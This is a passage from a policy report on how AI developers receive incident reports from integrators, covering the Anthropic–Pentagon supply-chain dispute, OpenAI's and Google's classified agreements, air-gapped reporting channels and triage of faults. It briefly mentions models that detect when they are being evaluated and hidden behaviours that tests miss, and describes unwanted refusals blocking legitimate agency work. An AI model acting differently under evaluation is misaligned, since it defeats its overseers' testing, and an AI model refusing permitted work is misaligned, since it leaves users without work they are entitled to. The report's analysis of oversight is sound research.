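The developer could promise not to suspend an integrator over an incident that the integrator reports on time and helps to fix. If this reduced the chance of suspension after a report from 20% to 2%, Carewell's expected cost of reporting would fall to $40,000, well below the cost of not reporting. The promise should exclude deliberate misuse and repeated failures, or a careless integrator could avoid suspension simply by reporting each incident. The developer would also need to keep the right to switch off a feature that is still endangering people.

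This protection would not stop the patient from suing. The developer could give up its right to have the integrator cover its costs, but then it might have to pay for Carewell's mistakes. It is more likely to accept a clause like the one in the American drug rule, under which a report is not necessarily an admission of fault.

A neutral intermediary could protect trade secrets better by removing the integrator's name and confidential details from each report before passing it to the developer. An intermediary working with several developers could also have alerted Kumma's next supplier to PIRG's findings. But the developer's engineers would have to send each question through the intermediary, which could delay their response by days while a faulty model is still in use. The integrator should therefore report serious injuries directly to the developer and use the intermediary for near misses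 and minor faults.

A developer can also make reporting a condition of access to something the integrator wants. Anthropic runs programmes that offer adjusted safeguards to vetted customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and it can attach extra terms to these programmes. A reporting duty would suit them because the customers may not easily find the same access elsewhere. A toymaker can more easily change suppliers, as FoloToy did, so a developer with stricter terms than its competitors may lose the customer and receive no further information about the product.

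## What developers can see on classified networks

An integrator working on a classified government network may not be free to report an incident, because the prompts, the answers and the purpose of the work can all be secret. Much of the public evidence about what a developer sees on these networks comes from a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

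The dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use its models for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, and within days the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes its products from military systems. Anthropic challenged the label in two federal courts.

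### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, since March 2025. It gets them through Anthropic's partners, such as cloud providers and defence contractors. On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed:

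- Claude Gov recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The scoring system could not block a request or change the model's behaviour.
- Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts.
- Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was in use. To change anything, it had to train a new model to replace the old one.
- Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version before approving it. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests, and only responded to feedback and requests.
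- The limits on use existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

These facts are undisputed only in the sense that the government submitted no evidence against them. They come from written declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector business. The government had a strong reason to contradict the declarations if it could, so the fact that it didn't is some evidence that they are accurate. But no independent expert inspected the systems for the court.

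The government initially gave a very different account. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, warned that Anthropic could disable its model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March, but a second declaration a week later discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

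Anthropic therefore knew less about Claude Gov than it knows about Claude on most commercial clouds. Someone at the Pentagon or a partner could presumably read the risk scores, but the order does not identify who could or establish whether anyone did. If nobody read them, the system recorded possible misuse, but the record had no effect.

The scores would also have missed malfunctions in response to harmless prompts. If the model reversed who was threatening whom when summarising an intercepted message, Anthropic would learn of the error only if the analyst noticed it and told someone who was allowed to pass it on.

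Testing before release cannot fully replace such reports. If a model makes a particular serious error once in 10,000 answers, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. In 100,000 real requests, the error would occur about ten times. The testers would probably approve the model without seeing the error, and only the people who later encountered it would know about it.

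In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's work. Refusals are easy to notice and annoying enough for users to report, but users are less likely to notice or report a plausible wrong answer.

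Anthropic declared that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, it had only ever received positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. Claude may have worked well, but a developer that cannot see prompts or scores would receive the same feedback if analysts were correcting the model's errors without telling anyone.

### Reports that Anthropic could see classified use

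In February 2026, before the lawsuit, press reports cited unnamed sources who said Anthropic could see classified use of its models. This seems to contradict the court record.

The two accounts are compatible if the sources meant indirect information. The court found that Anthropic had no "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon used its model, but partners may still have told it about that use. A contractor could have described its customers' tasks, or a cloud provider could have shared the number of requests. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting, so some of its staff may have discussed classified projects with the people working on them.

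The sources may also have been talking about more than one product. Defence contractors supplied the government with tools that contained Claude or were built with its help. Anthropic could have seen some of a contractor's work on an ordinary commercial account without seeing anything on the classified network.

The sources may also have been wrong. They are anonymous, so nobody can check what they knew. In February, a person sympathetic to Anthropic had a reason to suggest that the company could check whether the military respected its limits. In court, Anthropic benefited from showing that it could neither watch the military nor interfere. The court declarations are better evidence than the press reports because named executives made them and an opponent could rebut them.

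The public record does not show what information, if any, reached Anthropic from classified networks. If partners sent summaries, there is no public account of who wrote them, how often they came or whether they covered mistakes as well as successes. It is also unclear how Anthropic could have known whether classified users were respecting its two prohibitions. A developer's claim to have "visibility" is hard to assess without knowing what data it receives, who sends it and who decides what to leave out.

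### The question to Palantir

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The media later reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, which supplies software to the military, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Anthropic itself put these reports into the court record, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the second court's opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny.

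Anthropic denied that it had objected. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of its tools, which the government did not dispute. Anthropic later suggested in court that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

Michael nevertheless made it part of the case for the designation. In the memo of 2 March, he complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations, although the contract with the main contractor clearly permitted that use. He wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. He later explained in a declaration that the complaint referred to a comment one unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor.

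The San Francisco court gave the comment little weight. Its order does not mention Palantir or Venezuela. The court noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael also did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

A developer that wants to learn about incidents has to ask its integrators how they used its model. In this case, the Pentagon treated one such question as a sign that the developer might sabotage an operation. A contractor can easily mistake a question about whether the model worked properly for one about whether it should have been used. A contract for classified work could reduce this risk by specifying who at the developer may ask, who will answer, and that a question about performance is not an objection to the operation.

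### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

The San Francisco case concerned a law that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Judge Rita Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not one. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. An email that Michael sent Amodei about a new contract on 4 March, a day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, counted against the government. It said: "I think we are very close here."

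Lin set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The government won the second case on 25 September, when a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The person does not need a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

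Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Katsas had similarly remarked at the hearing in May that AI would be totally different in three months (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The majority could therefore find a risk in the next version even if it accepted that Anthropic had no control over a model already in use.

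The majority also cited past occasions when restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude prevented it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI.

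Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so Henderson concluded that it requires intentionally subversive and deceptive behaviour. On this view, the act does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

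The two rulings are compatible, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the surviving designation is enough to bar the military and its contractors from using Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, so Morse predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it will probably agree to a rehearing.

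If the ruling survives, the majority's reasoning could apply to other developers too, since any company that trains successive versions of a model shapes how the next one behaves. A developer might hesitate to ask for better monitoring if the Pentagon could describe the monitoring software as another way to manipulate the product.

### OpenAI's agreement

The Pentagon has nevertheless accepted a supplier with more technical control than Anthropic had. On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI reached an agreement to provide its models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes three arrangements that bear on monitoring:

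- The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI does not supply them for "edge" devices, such as a computer on board a drone.
- OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that it can update.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross its red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national-security work. The court's description of Claude Gov supports that criticism, since Anthropic had two firm prohibitions but no way to check compliance with either.

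OpenAI has not published details that affect how much it can verify. It does not specify in its statement whether cleared staff may read prompts, whether they see every alert, or what they may tell colleagues without clearances. It does say that its researchers will help improve the systems over time, so some information about faults presumably reaches the people who can fix them.

The contract's wording would also be hard to enforce with a classifier. The agreement permits "all lawful purposes" and, since an amendment on 2 March, states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Suppose an analyst uploads phone-location records and asks which phones visited a certain building twice. The classifier would have only numbers and places to work from, and those don't show whether the phones belong to Americans, whether a court approved the search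 or what the analyst intends. To find out, a cleared OpenAI employee would have to ask the Pentagon, which would have to be willing to answer.

The limit on autonomous weapons is similarly hard to check. It applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so OpenAI would have to know which rules apply to a particular operation. The cloud-only rule, which bans edge devices, is easier to check. OpenAI argues that this rule excludes fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. The rule does exclude a drone that must work without a connection, but a connected system could still send a request to the cloud and act on the answer. For that case, OpenAI relies on its classifiers, its staff and the contract.

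OpenAI also says that it keeps full control over its safety software, which presumably allows it to block individual requests. It says it could also terminate the contract if the government broke it. Termination is a much less targeted remedy, and OpenAI would first need to know about the breach.

All of this comes from OpenAI, including the contract extracts, which it chose to publish. Amodei, who runs a competitor, called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information, according to the San Francisco court's summary of the article. He wrote the memo within hours of losing the Pentagon's business. No independent test of OpenAI's arrangement is public.

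OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term that Anthropic had refused, and it can change its classifiers while the model is in use. That agreement would be hard to explain if the Pentagon's main worry had been that a supplier could interfere with a model. The D.C. Circuit majority's account of Anthropic's exclusion fits better. This suggests that the Pentagon will tolerate a good deal of technical oversight from a developer that does not claim the final say over lawful uses. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

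### Google's agreement

Google also has an agreement for classified work, but its terms are public only through press reports. According to those reports, Google must adjust its safety filters when the government asks, and it has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

A filter that Google must loosen on request protects more against accidents and unauthorised users than against the Pentagon's own decisions. If a filter blocks a cyber unit's request to analyse malware, the unit can ask for a change and Google has to make it. The filter would still block an employee who misused the system without a superior's support, unless the government had asked Google to remove it.

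Google could learn a little from these requests. If the government has to explain which tasks a filter is blocking, Google learns where its model refuses legitimate work, much as Anthropic did from the CDC. It would learn nothing about prompts that the filter let through, including any that the model answered incorrectly. It is also unclear from the reported terms whether Google can see prompts, classifier results or usage statistics on the classified network.

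### Seeing, objecting and stopping

A developer's right to see how its model is used, its right to object to a use and its power to stop that use are separate, and each of the three agreements combines them differently. People who debate these agreements publicly often treat all three as a single power of oversight.

| Agreement | Right to see | Right to object | Power to stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
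| Anthropic, Claude Gov | No prompts or risk scores; possibly information from partners | Two prohibitions in the contract | None over a model in use; it could presumably decline to supply the next one | Court record, based on Anthropic's declarations |
| OpenAI | Its own classifiers and cleared staff; access to prompts unclear | Limits in the contract, tied largely to existing law | Control of its safety software; termination for a breach | OpenAI's statement and selected contract terms |
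| Google | Not reported | No veto over lawful operations | Weak, because it must adjust filters on request | Press reports |

Anthropic had the strongest right to object to prohibited uses but almost no ability to detect them. Its prohibitions could still influence an official who wanted to respect the contract, or give a contractor's lawyer a reason to refuse a task. If a user ignored the prohibitions, Anthropic depended on someone else to notice and tell it.

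The right to see matters most for learning about incidents. With a short description of each serious malfunction, a developer could correct its next version, even if it had no say over any operation. The power to stop matters more for misuse, where a report delayed by weeks may be useless. But a developer can hardly use that power well if it sees only a fraction of the context.

### The case against oversight by the supplier

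The government's best argument is that soldiers need to know a tool will work when they depend on it. Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Unwanted refusals do occur, as the CDC found, although it was using a commercial model and Anthropic helped to resolve the problem.

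According to Michael's declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. The San Francisco court read this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer with minutes to respond to an attack would probably see it as an obstacle.

The second argument is that authority over military decisions should rest with elected leaders and the officials they appoint, because they answer for those decisions and a company's executives do not. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of technology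 that a mission depends on. In his view, a company may decline the government's business. Thayer had already filed a brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit.

Models are also hard to trust because nobody can fully inspect how they reach their answers. Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A test might miss a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. This is a reasonable concern about any supplier, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model or planned to.

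Secrecy is also a reason to limit what a supplier sees. A set of prompts can reveal a target or a source, and every additional reader could leak that information. Clearances reduce this risk but do not remove it.

### The case for it

Developers reply that they know their models' weaknesses better than the customer does. In an email to the Pentagon in January 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

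This argument supports monitoring more clearly than it supports a permanent prohibition. Whether a model is reliable at a task can be tested, and the answer may change with the next version. If the military and the developer both received records of errors, they could settle part of the disagreement with evidence. Without such records, Anthropic had to rely on its own training and testing, and the Pentagon had to rely on tests that Anthropic did not observe directly.

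Anthropic's objection to surveillance goes beyond reliability. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, a model can process millions of lawfully purchased records, far more than analysts could have read. Limiting a model to "lawful use" is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. Opponents can answer that Congress should fill this gap by changing the law, rather than a company filling it by contract. More monitoring would not resolve this disagreement, because both sides could know what the model did and still disagree about whether it should be allowed.

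OpenAI makes a narrower case. It accepts lawful uses but wants a technical way to check that the customer keeps to the agreed limits. The government has less reason to object to this, although a classifier that can block a request in the middle of an operation raises the same reliability concern.

Most of the government's arguments are about a developer's power to stop a model from working. A cleared employee who can read error reports but cannot change the running system cannot shut down a model during a raid. A developer that wants to learn about incidents on a classified network could therefore ask for the right to see them without also asking for the power to block use, which would stay with the customer. It could accept reports limited to a fixed list of details, such as the model version, the type of task and what went wrong, with the names of people, places and operations removed.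 Someone working for the customer would still have to approve each report before it left the network, and reporting laws would seldom require the customer to release it because of national-security exemptions.

Error reports would not reveal misuse that an agency had authorised, and the same is true of any customer that is itself the abuser. To detect it, the developer would need its own classifier results or cleared staff with access to the prompts, and even those staff would depend on the agency to explain the purpose of a request.

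## Getting incident information out of an isolated network

When a customer on an air-gapped network wants to report a fault, someone has to approve the report and take it off the network. The air gap also delays fixes and prevents the developer from receiving live telemetry (automatic measurements such as error rates and classifier results). Because the network's operator holds the only logs, a developer that hears of an incident cannot look up what happened.

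### What Google's offline product records

Google has sold an offline version of its Gemini models since August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The models run on Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software in the customer's own data centre, and Google's *Generative AI overview* confirms that they need no connection to Google. To install the software, someone downloads it elsewhere, carries it in on a portable drive, and compares a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, to make sure it hasn't been altered.

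Google's *Logging overview* describes audit logs, which record what users and administrators did, and operational logs, which record how the applications and machines behaved. The logging system runs inside the customer's data centre. By default, it keeps infrastructure audit logs for 2,000 days, platform audit logs for 400 days and operational logs for 90 days. These periods are much longer than the 30 days that AWS keeps Bedrock prompts, but the logs contain much less.

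Google's *Vertex AI (VAI)* gives a sample audit entry for a translation request. It records the account that sent the request, the time, the number of bytes in and out (128 and 60), and a code meaning that the request succeeded. It includes neither the original text nor the translation, so a translation that reversed the meaning of a message would also appear as a success. Gemini's entries may differ, since the audited operations Google lists are for translation, text recognition and speech. To investigate a wrong answer, the customer would probably need an application that saves prompts and answers.

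According to Google, the customer's access administrator decides who may view the stored platform audit logs. Google says infrastructure operators typically maintain the system and monitor its security alerts and logs, while platform administrators manage accounts and can also view logs. Administrators can send copies to security software of their choice, as Google's *Export logs to a SIEM system* explains, but none of this gives Google's engineers outside the network a copy.

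However, Google's terms for the offline product make its generative models available only as a "Google-Operated Solution", which presumably means that Google's staff or contractors run the system on site. They might be able to read the logs, but they would still need permission to tell colleagues outside.

The same terms require the customer to tell Google promptly about unauthorised use and security breaches, but not about false or harmful answers. They also give customers a reason to report faults in ordinary software, because the warranty covers a fault only if the customer reports it within 30 days of discovering it. Google supplies the generative models as a service, so this warranty does not appear to cover their answers. A developer could write a similar condition into its contract for a model.

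### Moving a report to a less secret network

The main concern when someone moves a file onto a more secret network is malicious software, but before a file leaves that network, a reviewer has to judge what a hostile reader could learn from it. A checksum can show that the file is unchanged, but not that it is safe to release.

A reviewed transfer might work like this:

1. The person who found the fault fills in a form on the secret network.
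2. A reviewer who understands the work and has authority to release information reads every field. The reviewer also looks for hidden content, such as earlier drafts and file properties.
3. Software rejects the file if it contains anything other than the permitted fields and values.
4. An approved gateway, or a person with a new disc, moves the file to the less secret network. Both sides record the transfer.

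A form with fixed choices makes the review faster, because software can check that "type of task" is one of ten permitted answers, while free text needs a careful human reader. The reviewer also has to know what has already left the network. One report might mention that a unit uses the model to translate intercepted calls, and another a translation fault at a particular base. Each could be harmless alone, but together they reveal where the unit works.

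### Why even counts can reveal operations

Suppose a model makes one translation error in every 1,000 requests, and an agency reports the number of errors each month. If that number rises from 10 to 60, a reader can infer that the agency's requests rose from about 10,000 to 60,000. If the agency also sorts the errors by language, the reader can guess which country the agency is watching.

Google sells a connected version of Gemini for customers' own data centres that exports detailed usage counts. The customer's data stays on site while Google manages the software, according to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. For each model, the counts cover successful and failed requests, unique users and the tokens processed per minute (Google). Most companies would consider these figures routine, but at a military headquarters they could reveal the size of a team and which nights it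 worked late.

Countries that fly the American F-35 fighter had a similar concern about its maintenance system, ALIS. The Register (2016) reported that each aircraft sent data to its squadron's server, which passed it to a national entry point and then to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in Texas. According to FlightGlobal, the data included training and flight logs as well as the aircraft's condition. Defense News (2019) reported that two partner countries had threatened to leave the programme over this.

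Lockheed received $26.1 million to develop controls that let partner countries "review and block messages" (FlightGlobal). A filter at each national entry point would let a country inspect its data before Lockheed received it. But The War Zone pointed out that the data was meant to help specialists find and fix problems. A country that blocks too much could hide a fault that other air forces share.

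An agency reporting AI errors can reveal less by giving rates instead of counts. In the translation example, the rate is one in 1,000 in both months. The agency can also delay the figures, combine them with other agencies' figures, or round them into bands, but each of these makes the figures less useful to the developer. For example, a band of 10 to 99 would hide the rise from 10 to 60 even if a new fault had caused it. The agency should send its routine reports on fixed dates, even when it has nothing to report, because an unscheduled report reveals that something has happened.

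### Six ways to inform the developer

The options below are ordered from least to most revealing. The times are rough estimates because they depend heavily on the agency and on how secret the work is.

| Option | Who must approve | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no statement of compliance | The official responsible for the contract | Days, perhaps once a year |
| Periodic counts by category | A security reviewer and the unit concerned | Weeks after each period ends |
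| Sanitised incident description | A security reviewer who knows the work | Days, or hours in an emergency |
| Reproduction on harmless data outside | A security reviewer, for the test material | One to several weeks |
| Review by the developer's cleared staff inside | The agency for access, then a reviewer for anything they pass on | Months to arrange, then days for each case |
| Review by an independent government body | Whoever has legal power to order the review, then a reviewer for what the developer receives | Months or longer |

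In a statement of compliance, an official tells the developer that they believe the agency followed the contract. The statement contains nothing that would help the developer fix a fault, and the official may sign it without checking. An earlier version of Google's terms for its offline cloud addressed this problem by requiring customers to report their software use in writing and help verify the report, and by letting Google audit them. A second yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone recorded a serious malfunction that quarter, would be more useful. If the answer was yes, the developer could ask for a description.

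Counts can show that invented sources are becoming more common than, say, mistranslations, but not why. They also mislead if users stop reporting a familiar fault, because the number falls even though the model has not improved.

A sanitised description is usually the first option that gives engineers useful information. It explains what went wrong but leaves out people, places and operations. It fails if the reviewer removes a technical detail that caused the fault, such as the length of a document. Before any incident occurs, the developer should therefore give reviewers a list of the details it needs.

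To reproduce a fault outside the network, someone has to find public or made-up material that triggers it. The developer can then study complete prompts and answers on its own machines. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested versions of Claude with prompts that imitated real work, so they may already have suitable material and staff. The attempt fails if the fault depends on something found only in the secret documents.

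The developer's cleared staff can examine the original conversation and ask the user about it. OpenAI's engineers might do this under the company's Pentagon agreement if they have access to prompts. Cleared staff can notice details that an analyst would not think to report. But a clearance does not automatically give them access to every secret programme, and what they learn may be hard to use if they can't describe it to the engineers who train the next version. They may also become reluctant to criticise a customer they work beside every day.

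An independent body, such as an inspector general (an official who audits a government agency), may see the prompts, the purpose of the work and the orders behind it, so it could learn the most about an incident. But it might give the developer only a one-sentence finding, which would be less informative than a sanitised description of the incident.

It also needs enough technical skill to check what the supplier tells it. In a case the Department of Defense described in 1994, government quality specialists could not review the software behind an urgent fault report. Their investigative report contained only the response from the contractor, Electrospace.

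### How the US Air Force reports faults

Makers of military equipment already receive fault reports from customers with secrets. Edwards Air Force Base's *Deficiency Reporting* (2026) sets out how this works at a base in California where the Air Force tests aircraft and weapons. The rules cover software as well as hardware:

1. Any member of a test team who believes that a system has a defect can start a report. The team should report a defect even if it expects no repair, because the record may help with later decisions.
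2. If the problem is unconfirmed, the team can record it as a "watch item" and collect more evidence. A board reviews these items every month. A problem that could kill someone, cause major damage or restrict combat readiness must skip this step.
3. For these serious problems, the team telephones the programme office, the government office that manages the system, within 24 hours of discovery. The written report follows within 48 hours. Other reports are due within 10 working days after the team validates the problem.
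4. If members of the team disagree about a report, they note the disagreement in it and send it anyway.
5. The programme office receives the report. An Air Force centre then decides which contractors should help to investigate.

Teams may not enter classified information in the ordinary reporting database. A separate version on a secret network accepts classified reports up to Secret, case by case. For anything more sensitive, the team must agree on a secure route with the programme office.

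An AI agency could copy most of this. A government office between the users and the developer can receive a full classified report and decide what each contractor needs to know, so the user does not have to work out who caused the fault or negotiate with the developer. The base also keeps faulty parts separate so that nobody can tamper with them. The equivalent for a model would be to save the prompt, documents and settings inside the network.

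A slow evaluation can delay a report, as it can under FedRAMP's rules, because the deadline for a minor fault starts only when the team confirms the fault. The document also describes a procedure at a test base, where finding faults is part of the job. An analyst has less time to write a report during an operation than test staff do, and the document does not show how many classified reports reach contractors.

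### A model that invents sources

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model on a secret network to summarise batches of reports. Each summary should cite the reports by number. An analyst looks up a citation and finds that no such report exists.

The application still has a list of the reports it gave the model. An engineer at the agency writes a short program that compares the list with every citation from the past month:

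| Reports in the batch | Summaries | Summaries with an invented source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 3,000 | 12 | 0.4% |
| More than 20 | 1,000 | 108 | 10.8% |

The fault is 27 times as common in large batches, so the length of the input may be the cause. Google's September 2025 overview listed a limit of 32,000 tokens at once for its offline models. If the agency's model has the same limit and each report is about 1,500 tokens, only 21 reports fit. The application may be cutting off the rest while still asking the model to cite every report.

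For a repair, the developer needs to know:

- the model version
- the settings, including the limit on input length and the application's general instructions
- the type of task, here a summary of several documents with citations
- the number and approximate length of the documents
- how often the fault occurs, and in which conditions
- what the error looks like, here a citation of a report that does not exist.

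The incident description does not need to include the target of the intelligence work, the place, the human or technical source behind any report, or the analyst's name. The agency could send this description: "When the model summarises more than 20 short reports, about one summary in ten cites a report that was not in the batch. With 20 or fewer, this is rare." It would add the model version and settings, but leave out the figure of 4,000 summaries, which would reveal how much work the agency does.

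The developer can use the frequency to decide how many tests to run. At a rate of 10.8%, 50 test summaries have a 99.7% chance of producing the fault at least once (1 − 0.892^50). At 0.4%, 50 tests would have only an 18% chance, and the developer would need about 750 for a 95% chance. Without the figures for large batches, the developer might run 50 tests on small batches, find nothing and close the case.

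Some facts that would help the developer find a fault may be secret. If the fault appeared only in reports written in one language, for example, naming the language could reveal the target. Google's overview says that its offline models understand more than 100 languages. With some extra computing, the developer could run 50 tests in each of 100 languages, 5,000 in total, and find the affected language without the agency naming it.

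Engineers could run all these tests on public news articles. If the fault did not appear, the agency could write fictional reports in the same layout as the real ones, provided the layout itself was not secret. In the meantime, it could limit batches to 20 reports and keep the citation checker running, neither of which requires a new model version.

### When the operator is the one misusing the model

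In the invented-sources example, the agency wants the fault repaired, and the developer can repair it without the secret details. With misuse, those details are often the evidence. Suppose the agency unlawfully uses the model to summarise reports on domestic political opponents. The reviewer would remove the names and the purpose, which show that the use was unlawful, and leave only a description of the model summarising 15 reports without an error. If senior officials had ordered the work, the people approving the incident report would also have a reason to block it.

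Under an American defence department rule, officials who suspect a supplier of fraud do not tell it about a planned investigation until government lawyers advise them how to proceed, according to the Defense Logistics Agency. If an agency itself misuses a model, there needs to be a way to report it without going through the agency's own managers.

Several other people could detect it:

- The agency's lawyers and compliance staff can compare requests with the legal authorisations for them. They are closest to the work, but they may answer to the officials who ordered it.
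- An inspector general, a court that authorises surveillance or a legislative committee may be able to demand records. They first need a reason to look, or a programme of random checks.
- Contractors who run the system may notice an unusual account or a sudden rise in volume. They seldom know the purpose, and they could lose their contract by complaining.
- Employees who use the model do know the purpose. They need a legally protected channel, because taking the evidence to a journalist could be a crime.

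The developer can make these checks easier without seeing any results. It could build the product so that users have to enter an authorisation number for sensitive tasks, and so that nobody can alter the logs unnoticed. If 40 of 500 requests had no valid number, an inspector could start with those 40. The inspector would also need the saved prompts, because a log entry like Google's sample shows who made a request and when, but not whom it was about.

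## Handling reports and testing whether they arrive

When a report arrives, the developer's staff have to find and fix the fault. They also have to judge whether a month with few reports had few incidents or some reports failed to arrive.

### From report to repair

Carewell, the invented firm whose chatbot told an arthritis patient to take her weekly methotrexate every day, sent the developer a short first notice. The developer's staff could handle it in seven steps:

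1. Confirm the model and version. Carewell may have named the wrong one, or a gateway may have sent the request to another company's model. Because Carewell buys through a cloud host, the developer asks the host to look up the request and keep the record.
2. Remove duplicates. The patient's daughter, the hospital and a journalist may all describe the same event. Staff link the reports but keep each one, because the hospital may know things the daughter did not. Two patients who received the same wrong advice are two incidents with one fault.
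3. Judge the severity from the harm so far, the number of people exposed and whether the fault is still active.
4. Reproduce the fault with the same request, documents and settings.
5. Look for it on other routes. The developer searches its own logs, asks cloud hosts to search theirs, and gives operators of isolated networks a test to run.
6. Act, starting with whatever stops the harm fastest.
7. Tell the other integrators that use the affected version. If some of them buy through a host or a gateway, the developer may not know who they are, and the host or gateway has to forward the warning.

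The number of complaints is a poor guide to severity. Suppose the model gives a dangerous dose in one of every 1,000 answers about medicines, and people ask 5,000 such questions a day. That makes five dangerous answers a day, most of which nobody will report. A fault that produces 500 wrong opening times a day will attract more complaints but is less urgent.

Reproducing a reported error takes many attempts because the same input can produce different outputs, as Rao and colleagues note. If engineers send Carewell's request 1,000 times and every answer is correct, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, an approximate 95% upper limit calculated by dividing three by the number of error-free attempts. At 5,000 questions a day, that rate would mean 15 dangerous answers a day. Rao and colleagues also mention models that detect when someone is evaluating them, so engineers should resend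 the original request with Carewell's own instructions instead of writing an obvious test.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) borrows three outcomes for alerts from cybersecurity. A true positive is a real incident, a benign positive is approved activity such as a security test, and a false positive is a false alarm. Reports from people need a fourth outcome, "not reproduced", for reports that staff can reopen when a similar one arrives. Otherwise staff might dismiss a rare fault as a false alarm each time someone reports it.

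O'Brien and colleagues recommend giving the process one owner, such as a security operations centre, a team that usually works around the clock. A security team will recognise a jailbreak but may not know that taking methotrexate daily can kill, so it also needs a pharmacist or doctor it can call. The developer should decide in advance who may act without further approval. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop it. A developer could similarly let the analyst on duty switch off a feature at night without waking an executive.

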